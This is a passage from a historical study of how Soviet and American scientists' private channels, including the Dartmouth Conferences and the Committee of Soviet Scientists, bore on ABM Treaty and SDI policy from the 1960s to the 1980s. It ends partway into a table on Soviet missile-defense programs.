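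He may have changed his mind in those three years. But Burr's documents show him defending Safeguard sites in August 1971 while admitting that he had "no military rationale" for them, and they show a great deal of concern about Congress and who would get the credit. Someone who read only his 1972 public statement would conclude that he had come to share the scientists' view. For Brezhnev and Kosygin, historians have mostly public statements and remarks to American diplomats.

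Some scholars doubt that the argument about stability explains American policy either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters could pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions the long-standing view that the superpowers based their cooperation on strategic stability. If the Americans, who invented the argument, signed for mixed reasons, the Soviets probably did too.

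The Soviets' actions are a little more informative than their statements. If they had fully accepted the American argument, they would have believed that their own defenses were dangerous as well as useless, and might have readily accepted the American offer of zero sites, made in August 1970. They preferred to keep Moscow's. They also went on adding warheads after 1972, although the treaty had removed one of the main reasons to do so. But they accepted strict limits on systems that did not yet exist, including any based in space, which is hard to explain if they saw the treaty only as a way to dispose of one failed project.

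Soviet leaders most likely believed half of the argument, that a large American defense would threaten their ability to retaliate. It is much less clear whether they also thought that a Soviet defense would threaten the Americans, and that this was bad for the Soviet Union. The treaty did not require them to think so, because each government only had to fear the other's defenses more than it valued its own.

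### What the archives could settle

Historians know what kind of document to look for because they have found it for an earlier case, the talks on a nuclear test ban. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites files on those talks from the former Central Committee archive. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that might help resolve technical disagreements in the official negotiations. Three weeks later the president of the Academy asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party Secretariat considered the request on 23 February. The files show that Pugwash business reached the party leadership and was recorded there, but they show the leadership deciding only whether scientists could attend a meeting, not taking their advice.

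The most useful papers on missile defense would be the ones Timerbaev handled: his file of American approaches, Gromyko's note of early 1966, and the replies from the Defense Ministry and Shchukin's commission. The file would show how many of the reports came from scientists and how many from diplomats, and whether Millionshchikov and his colleagues recommended the American proposal or merely passed it on.

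The Soviet delegations' reports on Udaipur and on the SADS meetings of 1964 and 1967 would be nearly as useful. If Millionshchikov called the American idea crazy in his official report on Udaipur and defended it in a later one, the first step of Evangelista's argument would have much more support than Gell-Mann's memory, and the third step would have its first direct support.

The fourth step depends on the instructions that the Politburo gave its SALT delegation in 1969 and 1970, and on any record of the discussion behind them. If those papers contain warnings that Soviet defenses would provoke the Americans to build more missiles, they would strongly support Evangelista's argument, particularly if they cite the Academy. If they focus on the failures of the Moscow system and the number of planned Safeguard sites, the scientists' influence would look minor. The dates of the technical reports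 on the Moscow system also matter, because Soviet leaders would have needed little persuading if they had already given up on it by 1969.

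## The Dartmouth Conferences and missile defense, 1960 to 1992

In July 1971, a Dartmouth meeting led to a long conversation with Kosygin about arms control, while the two governments were still negotiating how many ABM sites each could have. From 1983, a Dartmouth task force discussed arms control for most of SDI's existence. Few scientists had better opportunities to influence policy on missile defense. But very little of what participants said about it has become public, and when they later described what the conferences had achieved, they talked about trade, Afghanistan and Gorbachev.

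### How the conferences worked

The idea for the Dartmouth Conferences came from President Eisenhower. Graham (1973), in *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding*, writes that respected private citizens with access to their governments would discuss common problems off the record. The governments would review their proposals, and officials could then negotiate without losing face. Eisenhower sent Norman Cousins to suggest this to Moscow, and the Soviets agreed on the fifth or sixth try. Cousins wanted a place far from cities and reporters, so he turned to the president of Dartmouth College, an old hunting and fishing companion who had worked at the State Department.

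The conferences always had some official involvement. The organizers planned the first one in consultation with the State Department, and the Ford Foundation paid for it, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). The Soviet host was the Soviet Peace Committee, an official body, and Soviet participants needed permission to attend. Around 1970, Georgi Arbatov's institute for the study of the United States became a second Soviet host, and the Kettering Foundation of Ohio began sponsoring the American side.

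The third conference happened to meet during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Cousins said the meeting led to his carrying messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII. He credited that mission with freeing a Catholic bishop from a Soviet prison and with bringing the two countries closer to arms talks.

Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who had helped draft the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel, joined the Dartmouth Conferences in 1981. He described the rules to Metta Spencer, a Canadian peace activist, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992). The year in the title must be wrong, since he mentions the September 1993 handshake between Rabin and Arafat. Full conferences took place every 18 to 24 months. Nobody read papers, because Saunders thought that people at academic conferences worry about their own papers and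 don't listen. Each side opened a subject with a statement of about ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five. Participants could not tell outsiders who had said what. Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet participant who later ran Russia's foreign intelligence service, told Saunders that each meeting should start where the last one had stopped, so that they would not repeat old complaints.

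These rules suited questions about politics and intentions better than questions about missile defense. In four minutes, a speaker could say that he feared a defense but could not present the kind of calculation on which the American case at Udaipur had depended.

### Kiev and the Kremlin, July 1971

The sixth conference met in Kiev from 12 to 16 July 1971. Frank Church of Idaho and Mark Hatfield of Oregon were the first US senators to take part in a Dartmouth conference. Church's report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee appears in *Interview with Kosygin* (Church 1971), which also reprints the conference's joint communiqué and an article by Hatfield.

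The three official topics were trade, the environment and the United Nations, but according to the communiqué, participants also spent much of the discussion on disarmament. They hoped that the deal Nixon had announced on 20 May would soon lead to important decisions, so they in effect endorsed limits on missile defense. However, the communiqué does not mention missile defense, and neither Church nor Hatfield reports that anyone in Kiev discussed it.

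At least two of the people there could have discussed it in detail, because George Kistiakowsky belonged to SADS and Arbatov had attended its December 1967 meeting. They may well have returned to the subject over dinner. Hatfield found that the Soviets began their formal statements with routine attacks on "American imperialism", even in the session on the environment, but were more flexible at meals.

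On 16 July, after the conference, Kosygin met four of the Americans in his Kremlin office for nearly two and a half hours. They were Church, the retired general James Gavin, the banker David Rockefeller and Charles Yost, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The group did not include Kistiakowsky or any other scientist. There was no verbatim transcript, but Church wrote his account from his own notes and Yost's more detailed ones, and tried to keep his opinions out of it.

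Church's account does not mention missile defense by name. Church raised the SALT talks and said that satellites now allowed each country to watch the other, so they could reach agreements without complete trust. Kosygin replied that many other problems depended on arms control. Both countries had more than enough strategic weapons, he said, and an agreement should preserve the status quo so that neither could "take another leap forward". He also wanted some trust, because a country could claim to have abolished its weapons and hide them in "closed laboratories". Wiesner and Millionshchikov had disagreed about trust in much the same way in 1967.

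Kosygin may have used "leap forward" to mean the growth of Safeguard into a nationwide defense, but he could just as well have meant MIRVs or any other new weapon, and nobody asked him which. He also had a reason to be vague, because his negotiators were bargaining over the number of sites and he would not have wanted to reveal their terms to a senator and a banker.

In this account Kosygin no longer justifies missile defense as a way of saving lives, as he had in 1967. The Americans in his office cannot have caused that change, because Soviet negotiators had already accepted, in 1970, the American offer to limit defenses to the two capitals. If Dartmouth influenced that decision, it must have done so through one of the first five conferences, all held in the 1960s, and neither Church nor Graham mentions missile defense in connection with any of them.

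### The credit for trade

The evidence that Dartmouth influenced trade is stronger. Nixon and Brezhnev proposed expanding trade at the Moscow summit of May 1972, and Graham wrote in 1973 that their proposals had their "genesis" at the Kiev conference. According to Graham, the Soviets called four American trade specialists off their bus after midnight and flew them to Moscow, where Kosygin talked to them for about four hours. Kosygin then asked them to tell Nixon that he heartily agreed with the conference's recommendations on trade.

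Church, who attended, describes a shorter meeting that also covered the environment, arms control and the United Nations. The general, the senator and the former ambassador there were not trade specialists, although Gavin by then chaired a consulting company. Church reports no message for Nixon, but says Rockefeller told Kosygin that the Nixon administration had already taken some steps to expand trade, so "genesis" is too strong a word.

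A proposal did move from a private meeting to the Soviet premier and on to more detailed work. Kosygin suggested that American companies help mine Siberian copper and take payment in copper, and he told Rockefeller which Soviet agency to approach. Rockefeller named a White House official who might handle the American side. At the next conference, in December 1972, a group led by Rockefeller spent four days on practical questions such as prices and credit. This does not show that Dartmouth caused the trade proposals at the summit.

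These accounts contain nothing comparable for missile defense. To make the same kind of case, a historian would need to find a proposal made at Dartmouth, a Soviet official who received it, and a later change in the Soviet position. Kosygin also seems to have expected arms control to help trade, not the reverse. He told the Americans that if the two countries could settle the problem of nuclear arms, they should be able to arrange normal trade.

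### The arms control task force

By 1981 US-Soviet relations were bad again. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and the US Senate had never approved SALT II, the 1979 treaty on offensive weapons. The Dartmouth participants met that year and asked what had happened to détente. Their answers concerned both the arms race and conflicts in countries such as Angola and Afghanistan, so they set up a smaller task force for each subject. Saunders and Primakov led the one on regional conflicts.

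Doty, who also led SADS, and Arbatov led the arms control group. It began work in April 1983, a few weeks after Reagan announced SDI on 23 March, and met 15 times by 1992. In 1967 Doty had not been sure who in Moscow his channel reached. Arbatov, however, was a member of the party's Central Committee, and by 1985 he was a key adviser to Gorbachev on relations with Washington. SDI was so central to the official arms talks at the time that the two men must have discussed it.

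Good access did not help much when the Soviet leaders did not want to talk. The Soviets walked out of the nuclear arms talks in Geneva in late 1983. When the Dartmouth group met the following March, its American members found the Soviets unexpectedly negative, according to The Harvard Crimson. The Soviets then announced that they would not return to the talks until Reagan showed with "clear deeds" that he was serious.

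Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, was also in Moscow that month. A source note in the Office of the Historian's *February 1984–June 1984* shows that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, met on 8 March to discuss the visit. According to a State Department record, a Soviet contact told Jack Matlock of the White House staff that "consultations with Scowcroft" had begun. But a press article in the CIA's files reports that senior Soviet officials rebuffed Scowcroft and General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, after seeming eager to talk to them.

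None of these three documents mentions Dartmouth, but the dates fit, and Scowcroft was probably traveling with the Dartmouth group. If he was, the episode shows that an American president took the channel seriously and that Soviet leaders could close it whenever they liked.

The full conference returned to Dartmouth College in May 1984, with 18 Americans and 12 Soviets. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984) reported that arms control was on the agenda, but that the organizers kept the press out and issued no public statements. A spokesman for the Americans told the Crimson that they were looking for "alternatives to not talking", but would not describe even the opening speeches. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had worked in Reagan's White House, doubted that the meeting would have much effect.

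### Arbatov on SDI and a first strike

Arbatov explained in public what he thought was wrong with SDI. In September 1985 the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Scheer asked him, in *He Rules Out Unilateral Concessions*, why SDI mattered if, as the Soviets claimed, it would not work. Arbatov answered that SDI would never stop every missile, but could work as a leaky defense that, together with other weapons, would "offer first strike capability". The Soviet Union would then be unable to make deep cuts and would have to add weapons. He said it would develop weapons to counter SDI rather than copy it. After a few years, there would be so many unverifiable weapons that negotiations would become impossible.

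American scientists had been warning their Soviet colleagues since 1964 that even an imperfect missile defense could help a country that struck first. No Soviet participant at the December 1967 meeting, including Arbatov, mentioned a first strike. In 1985, Arbatov was making the same argument against the American missile defense program.

Doty and his colleagues probably deserve little credit for this, because the Soviet government had already made the charge. Soviet leaders responded to Reagan's speech by accusing the United States of seeking a first-strike capability and trying to take away the Soviet ability to retaliate, according to Podvig (2013). They did so immediately, before the task force had begun its work. If Arbatov learned the argument from Americans, he could have done so at any time in the previous two decades, from SADS or from reading McNamara.

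Arbatov's version was more careful than the official charge about American intentions, because he talked about what a leaky defense could do, whatever its builders intended. In the same interview he came close to answering how many missiles would be enough, a question Doty had asked without success in 1967. Arbatov said that for rational people ten weapons, or hundreds at most, would be enough to prevent a war, but that American strategies were irrational. This makes his objection to SDI easier to understand, because even a leaky defense might stop a force of ten.

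However, Arbatov was talking to an American newspaper two months before Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet, and he had good reason to make SDI look dangerous to its readers. The interview gives a sophisticated version of the stated Soviet position, which may or may not reflect what he actually feared. A closed meeting with Doty, whom he had known for almost twenty years, was a much better place to find out. Doty could have asked him whether anyone in Moscow really expected an American first strike, which other weapons made a leaky defense so threatening, and how small SDI would have to be before the Soviets stopped worrying. If he did ask, neither the press reports of 1984 nor Saunders's interview gives the answers.

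### Whose minds changed

Spencer was writing a book on how the peace movement had influenced Soviet policy. In the Russian Peace and Democracy interview, she asked Saunders for examples of people who had changed their views at Dartmouth, and he gave two.

The first concerned Afghanistan. In 1981 the Soviet participants refused to believe that their invasion had killed SALT II. They thought President Carter had wanted to get out of the treaty and used the invasion as an excuse. The Americans told them that no Senate would approve a major treaty with a country voters had just stopped trusting. By 1983 or 1984, Saunders said, Arbatov and his colleague Vitaly Zhurkin had begun to accept this.

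In the second example, the Americans changed their minds. In the spring of 1988, Arbatov brought a group of Gorbachev's supporters to a conference in Austin, Texas. Many Americans still suspected that Gorbachev was a traditional communist putting on an act. Saunders thought that the visitors' sincerity and personal stories convinced the Americans in the room that Gorbachev meant what he said.

Both examples are believable, and both concern how one country judged the other's politics, a subject the Dartmouth rules suited well. The first has some bearing on arms control, since the Soviets learned why a treaty can fail in Washington for reasons unrelated to missiles. Neither is about missile defense, but Saunders ran the other task force, and Doty might have had better examples.

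Gorbachev's "new political thinking" gave up much of the old Soviet view of foreign policy. Saunders believed that nearly everyone who wrote its main articles and speeches between 1985 and 1988 had taken part in Dartmouth or a similar dialogue. He recalled Arbatov saying that Dartmouth's most important product was the people whose minds had changed. But the same Soviet specialists on America went to many of these meetings, so it is hard to say what any single meeting contributed. Some of the specialists may also have wanted to go because they were already open to American ideas.

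Arbatov was more cautious in his own interview with Spencer (1992), in *Georgy Arbatov (Gorbachev's turn to right), 1992*. He said that some ideas from the Palme Commission, an international disarmament group he had belonged to, had reached Gorbachev, and that some Pugwash ideas might have too but were very difficult to trace. He does not mention Dartmouth in the published transcript. This is weak evidence against its influence, because Spencer did not ask him about it there, and she later told Saunders that Arbatov had mentioned it to her.

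The publisher's summary of Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained*, the main history of the conferences, gives the most confident verdict, which is that their impact cannot be measured precisely but "was substantial". Voorhees used planning documents and many interviews, and his book is the obvious place to look for what Doty and Arbatov's group said about SDI. But he was an associate of the Kettering Foundation, which had paid for much of Dartmouth, and Saunders and Zhurkin wrote a concluding chapter, so the book is partly the participants' own assessment. Even if Dartmouth substantially influenced relations in general, that would not show that it influenced missile defense.

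The Dartmouth Conferences probably helped some influential Soviets understand American politics. On this evidence, they deserve no credit for the ABM Treaty, and their effect on Soviet policy toward SDI is unknown.

### What secrecy cost

The participants had good reasons for keeping quiet. In 1960 Americans remembered people losing their jobs in the 1950s over suspected communist sympathies, and Saunders said neither side wanted to advertise its involvement. The habit lasted, and according to the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, the group did not make a public appeal to the two governments until December 2019.

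The record of the Dartmouth Conferences is very hard to use because the rules barred anyone from saying who had said what. The Kettering Foundation published the substance of the discussions some time after each conference, but the names matter a great deal for the history of SDI. A warning that SDI would prevent deep arms cuts was far more important if it came from a Central Committee member than from a scholar nobody in the Kremlin listened to. Without a name and a date, a historian cannot check whether the same person later gave the same advice in Moscow, or whether an American took the warning back to Washington.

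The ban on papers also means that one kind of evidence is missing. Dartmouth participants had no reason to write anything like Wiesner's discussion paper of December 1967, which shows exactly how far the American position had moved since Udaipur.

The remaining source is memory, which is unreliable even when the witness is honest. Saunders's task force had worked hard on Afghanistan, yet he could not remember which year the Soviets announced their withdrawal. Graham wrote less than two years after the Kosygin meeting and still got its length and the Americans' professions wrong. Readers can correct him only because Church published his notes. The task force's rules prevented anyone from publishing notes of its 15 meetings.

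SADS also met in private, but one of the Americans took minutes, so historians can read what Shchukin asked about missile defense in 1967. Saunders told Spencer he thought Kettering had general summaries of some Dartmouth meetings from about 1970 onward. Any summaries of the arms control task force's meetings between 1985 and 1987 would be especially valuable, because Gorbachev was then deciding how much to demand on SDI and Arbatov was advising him.

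## How Soviet scientists responded to SDI, 1983 to 1985

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan went on television to defend his military budget. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80 percent of the speech concerned the Soviet threat and the need to rearm against it. Near the end, he called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy missiles in flight.

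In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted to stop relying on it. He asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. Kosygin had told reporters in London almost the same thing in 1967.

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied in *Pravda* four days after Reagan's speech proposing missile defenses. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he accused the United States of seeking missile defenses to gain a first-strike capability, which would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. The two governments had switched sides since the 1967 Glassboro summit, where the Americans argued against missile defenses and the Soviets defended them.

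### Why Moscow connected SDI with a first strike

Reagan conceded in his speech that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and the United States was building new offensive weapons at the time. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the Reagan administration at first planned to deploy more than 10,000 highly accurate warheads to attack targets such as missile silos. The warheads were to go on the land-based MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile, cruise missiles, and the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes.

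Accuracy mattered because a hardened silo can survive all but a very close explosion, and the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on large missiles in silos. In the example in the first section, country A destroys 900 of B's 1,000 missiles, and A's defense then stops most of the rest. A Soviet planner could see the new American missiles as the means for such a strike and SDI as the defense against the surviving missiles.

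American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American estimate for 1983 that the Soviets would probably have little confidence in their defenses against a full attack, but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

In November 1983, Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Academy's Space Research Institute, told visiting Americans that the Soviet public saw a U.S. drive toward a first strike. He gave several reasons. The United States had refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, it wanted very accurate missiles, and some of its officials had talked about winning a nuclear war. It was also deploying the Pershing II and planned to put the MX in vulnerable silos. One of the visitors, Jeremy Stone, published his diary of the trip as the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS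 Visit to Moscow Initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983).

Soviet analysts were suspicious of the plan to put the MX in vulnerable silos because a missile that cannot survive an attack is most useful to a country that fires first. But the Pentagon had spent years looking for a safer place for the MX and had not found one that Congress would accept, so a presidential commission recommended the old Minuteman silos in April 1983. As with Sentinel in 1967, Soviet analysts were looking for strategy in a decision that owed a lot to domestic politics.

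Soviet officials paid much less attention to SDI in private than Andropov's reply suggests. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defense industry. They include agendas for about 20 meetings of the Military-Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, and none of the agendas has an item related to Reagan's plan. The Soviets did, however, go to great lengths to make sure that Moscow's defenses could intercept the Pershing II. They probably did fear a first strike in 1983, but SDI, which did not formally exist until January 1984, was still a small part of that fear.

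### What the Reagan administration feared

Reagan's officials also worried about a Soviet first strike. They took office in 1981 convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). All three authors opposed SDI, but the administration explained its policy the same way. American strategists had worried for years that the big Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos. Reagan also pointed to a Soviet lead in conventional weapons in his speech, Time reported in *Reagan for the Defense*.

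Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that missile defenses could "increase stability" by making a pre-emptive attack less useful. His comments appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), which adds that he had reportedly opposed the speech before Reagan gave it. The Army had similarly argued in the 1960s that a defense would leave Soviet planners unsure which warheads would get through.

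Perle and Andropov could both be right. An imperfect missile defense makes a first strike against its owner less certain to succeed, but it also helps an owner who strikes first withstand weak retaliation. Which effect matters more depends on who is expected to strike first, and each government expected the other to do so.

Some supporters of SDI had a more competitive aim. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had advised Reagan's campaign, wanted a "technological end-run on the Soviets" that would use the American lead in space to offset Soviet advantages in nuclear missiles. He wrote that all of Reagan's advisers had agreed to this approach, at least in principle. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the passage in *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) to embarrass the administration, but it would also have alarmed a Soviet reader.

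Reagan suggested that a future president might share the technology with Moscow. If he was sincere, this would have answered the Soviet objection that one side would have a shield before the other. But the Federation pointed out that his administration would not even sell the Soviets ball bearings, for fear of their military use.

### The letters of 1983

In von Hippel's version of a story American participants have often told, the Committee of Soviet Scientists (CSS) wrote to the Federation of American Scientists a few months after the speech. The CSS was a new group within the Soviet Academy. The Federation was a lobbying group that veterans of the American atomic bomb project had founded in 1945. Von Hippel was its chairman and Stone its director. In the letter, the CSS recalled that American physicists had persuaded their Soviet colleagues that missile defense was futile and dangerous,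 and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds.

The letter that the Federation printed in May 1983 is instead an appeal to "all scientists of the world", dated 18 April, a month before the CSS existed. It does not ask the Americans whether they have changed their minds or mention the earlier talks. Von Hippel told Metta Spencer, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, that the people who wrote it were not the same group as the CSS. He and his colleagues may have remembered their interpretation of the appeal rather than its contents.

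In the appeal, Soviet scientists declared that no effective defense against nuclear weapons was possible. They argued that a missile defense would do little for a country facing a massive surprise attack and would best suit "the attacking side", which could use it to weaken the retaliation. The Americans had used this last point as the fourth premise of their argument at Udaipur. Soviet scientists were now warning publicly about a first strike, which no Soviet participant had mentioned in his own remarks at the Moscow meeting in December 1967.

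The scientists' appeal also repeated what Andropov had said three weeks earlier, so it is weak evidence of what they thought privately. They said their conclusion came from "strict scientific analysis", although the CSS did not finish its study of space-based defenses until November. Some of them could draw on earlier work, however. Around 1980 the Central Committee had reviewed a Soviet proposal to put missile interceptors in orbit and rejected it as too expensive and too vulnerable. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Academy, took part in that review.

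Stone and von Hippel replied to Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Academy, that their Federation held "completely to the same views" that had led to the ABM Treaty. They thanked Artsimovich, Millionshchikov and Andrei Sakharov for supporting those views early on, and said most American scientists shared them. They also noted that both countries were continuing research on missile defense, a fact the Soviet appeal had left out.

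Few other Americans seem to have answered. Alexandrov responded warmly, and Stone proposed a visit. The Soviet government had denied Stone a visa in 1980, when he wanted to complain about its treatment of Sakharov, the dissident physicist it had exiled to Gorky. Stone made clear that he would complain this time too.

### The talks in Moscow and Tbilisi

Velikhov set up the CSS at a conference in Moscow on 19 May 1983 and became its chairman. He held the same post in the Academy that Millionshchikov had held in the 1960s, and he wanted to teach a new generation of Soviet scientists about arms control. The committee's other leading members were Sagdeev; Sergei Kapitza, a physicist and television presenter; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military specialist at Arbatov's institute. After some argument, the committee decided to carry out studies as well as issue declarations, which Stone thought was a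 startling improvement.

Stone, von Hippel, John Holdren and John Pike arrived on 20 November, and most of the talks took place in Tbilisi, Georgia. The CSS presented its paper on American space-based defenses. Alexei Vasiliev, of Arbatov's institute, added that such defenses would make a first strike more attractive because they would work much better against retaliation. Stone had spent years before 1972 trying to persuade Soviet scientists of this, and he wrote in his diary that they "certainly understand it now".

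Vasiliev went further, saying that a space-based defense would cost at least $400 billion. At that price, he argued, the Americans could only be planning a system of limited effectiveness, so they must intend to use it to intercept a weakened Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. The Americans present agreed that a leaky defense would be most useful in that role, but they did not agree that anyone in Washington had chosen it for that reason. A government can waste money on a defense that it sincerely hopes will work. Stone thought this disagreement over motives made a joint press conference risky.

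Over breakfast in Tbilisi, he and Pike discussed the related problem of how much to stress the danger of a first strike. Stressing it would encourage a rather unreal style of analysis in which each side imagines the other's perfect attack, but playing it down would make it harder for them to stop the weapons.

Sagdeev asked the visitors whether Americans really thought the United States was behind. Much of Reagan's policy depended on the answer, but Stone's diary does not record a reply, and none of the four Americans was well placed to give one. When von Hippel spoke on Soviet television, he said the two groups agreed that the superpowers' nuclear forces were roughly equal and that effective defense was impossible. Reagan rejected both ideas. At the 1967 meeting, Doty had said that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the Johnson administration's, so the Soviets had heard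 something like the official American fear then, whereas in 1983 they mostly heard from critics of the official view.

The Soviet scientists would discuss only American space-based defenses. When the visitors asked why, the Soviets answered that only the American side had proposed any. They did not mention their own country's work on space weapons. Velikhov, who opened the talks, had helped review the Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors about three years earlier. The Soviet Union had also been working since 1976 on Skif, a laser weapon that would orbit the Earth and attack satellites.

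The two groups agreed to hold a joint conference in the United States the following May on strengthening the ABM Treaty. In December Velikhov and three colleagues flew to Washington for a forum that Senator Edward Kennedy had organized on the climatic effects of nuclear war.

### The talks between the academies

Soviet and American scientists also met less publicly, through two committees separate from the CSS. When SADS lost the support of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Doty and others continued its work through the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which the US National Academy of Sciences created in 1980. Its members included the physicists Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky, Marvin Goldberger and Charles Townes, who had all advised the American government. In 1982 Velikhov became chairman of a matching Soviet committee, and the two groups met once or twice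 a year.

These Americans had better connections in Washington than Stone's group and were more cautious. Von Hippel writes that his Federation was free to work with the Soviets in a more "freewheeling" way. According to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), he learned only later that the CSS was already talking to the academy committee.

The academy talks were also vulnerable to politics. Elena Bonner, Sakharov's wife, told Stone that in October 1982 the Soviets had threatened to break off the talks if the American delegation had lunch with her. Goldberger, who led the delegation, denied this and said the Americans had simply not wanted to begin with a provocation.

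In their published recollections, the participants say very little about what the two committees told each other about SDI. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran say that Sagdeev and Velikhov benefited from talking to senior American physicists, which is plausible but not specific. As with the Dartmouth arms control task force, which Doty also led, it is impossible to say which arguments the academy talks added.

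### The case for an asymmetric response

The Soviet Union could answer SDI by building a similar system or by looking for cheaper ways to defeat the American one. Soviet scientists called the second option an asymmetric response. The summary of the CSS study, which the Federation of American Scientists printed in January 1984, explains why they preferred it.

The study considered laser stations that would orbit the Earth and burn through the skin of rising missiles. The intensity of the beam depends on the power of the laser and the area of its mirror, since a wider mirror can focus the light on a smaller spot. The CSS thought the United States might have a prototype with a 5-megawatt laser and a 4-meter mirror in eight to ten years. About 18 such stations could destroy only about 15 missiles from a mass launch, or up to 100 if the Soviets spread their launches over 15 minutes.

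Destroying 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds would take far larger stations, each with a 60-megawatt laser, a 15-meter mirror and at least 700 tonnes of fuel instead of 45. The larger laser and mirror would make the beam about 170 times as intense. The United States would need a new rocket much bigger than the Space Shuttle to put these stations into orbit.

Adding more layers of defense would help, but not enough. If each of three layers stopped 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, one in a thousand would get through. An attack by 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each would then cause ten nuclear explosions.

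The attacker, meanwhile, could use several fairly simple countermeasures:

- Coating a missile with heat-absorbing material forces the laser to stay on it for longer, so each station destroys fewer missiles. The CSS calculated that missiles able to withstand 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimeter would defeat the first-generation system altogether.
- Spinning the missile spreads the heat around its body.
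- Engines that burn out sooner leave the laser less time to work.
- Decoys can confuse whatever part of the defense deals with warheads in space.
- The stations are themselves satellites in predictable orbits, and the attacker can shoot at them.

The CSS estimated that one layer of an effective system would need at least 50 stations and cost roughly $400 billion, and that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 percent as much, or $4 to $8 billion. In 1967 McNamara had thought the Soviets could overcome an American defense for about a quarter of its cost, so the CSS was claiming a much greater advantage for the attacker. The CSS figures were rough estimates by opponents of the program for a system nobody had designed. But the Pentagon's chief engineer, Richard DeLauer, who had no reason to help the Soviet case, told Congress that it would be "staggered by the cost".

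An asymmetric response would be cheaper than a Soviet SDI but not necessarily safer. Sagdeev told the Americans in Moscow that the Soviet Union could not afford to spend on the scale of SDI and would have "its own approach". He said that adding missiles and warheads would be cheaper and more effective, and implied that Moscow would abandon the SALT I limits if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. American scientists had predicted exactly this reaction at Udaipur, and it would have confirmed the Reagan administration's worst fears.

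### How much the Soviets learned from Garwin

Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, was one of the best-known American critics of missile defense. Von Hippel writes that he "played a key role" in teaching Soviet scientists about the weaknesses of the American proposals. These included the vulnerability of huge laser stations in orbit and the difficulty of telling light decoys from warheads. The CSS study reached conclusions similar to his.

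Garwin was probably most useful on the details of American plans. The Soviets already knew how hard it was to build laser weapons. Terra-3, their program to shoot down warheads with lasers, had ended in 1978 after failing to reach the necessary performance. The 2025 appreciation of Velikhov, which Garwin co-wrote, says that the Soviet review of orbiting interceptors around 1980 helped prepare Velikhov for the argument over SDI. It does not say that Garwin taught him the case against missile defense.

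Garwin may have mattered more as an expert whom Soviet scientists could cite. Like Wiesner in 1967, he publicly attacked his own government's program, so they could show their superiors that a leading American weapons expert expected SDI to fail. This is an inference, since the surviving accounts do not describe such a conversation.

### D-20 and SK-1000

Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, claimed that Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders to play down missile defense in the 1970s and 1980s. Von Hippel similarly writes that Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet laser defenses in 1983 and that the CSS then recommended an asymmetric response. By his account, within about two years of September 1985, Moscow had phased out most of the Soviet SDI programs that Gorbachev had "inherited".

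Kataev's papers confirm that the scientists gave skeptical advice. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission asked Velikhov to lead a secret study of laser and particle-beam weapons. His group, which included scientists, officers and people from the defense industry, concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

Soviet leaders did not follow this advice at first. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research programs on missile defense and space weapons. Velikhov was already advising Gorbachev by then. Many of the projects were older, but the decision to combine and expand them was made under Gorbachev's leadership. Eight weeks later, *Time* published an interview in which he called missile defense "sheer fantasy".

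D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defenses. Its main project was A-135, a new system for Moscow, and two more ambitious systems were to follow it. D-20 also included S-550, a mobile or at least relocatable defense for especially important sites. If S-550 was truly mobile, the ABM Treaty banned its development.

SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, was closer to Reagan's idea. It included research on destroying missiles with directed energy and on weapons that could strike the Earth from space, but its most advanced projects were anti-satellite weapons. The ministry also added nearly every Soviet space program of the time to SK-1000, including the Mir space station, probably to make their funding more secure.

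| Project | Program | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | Defend Moscow | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
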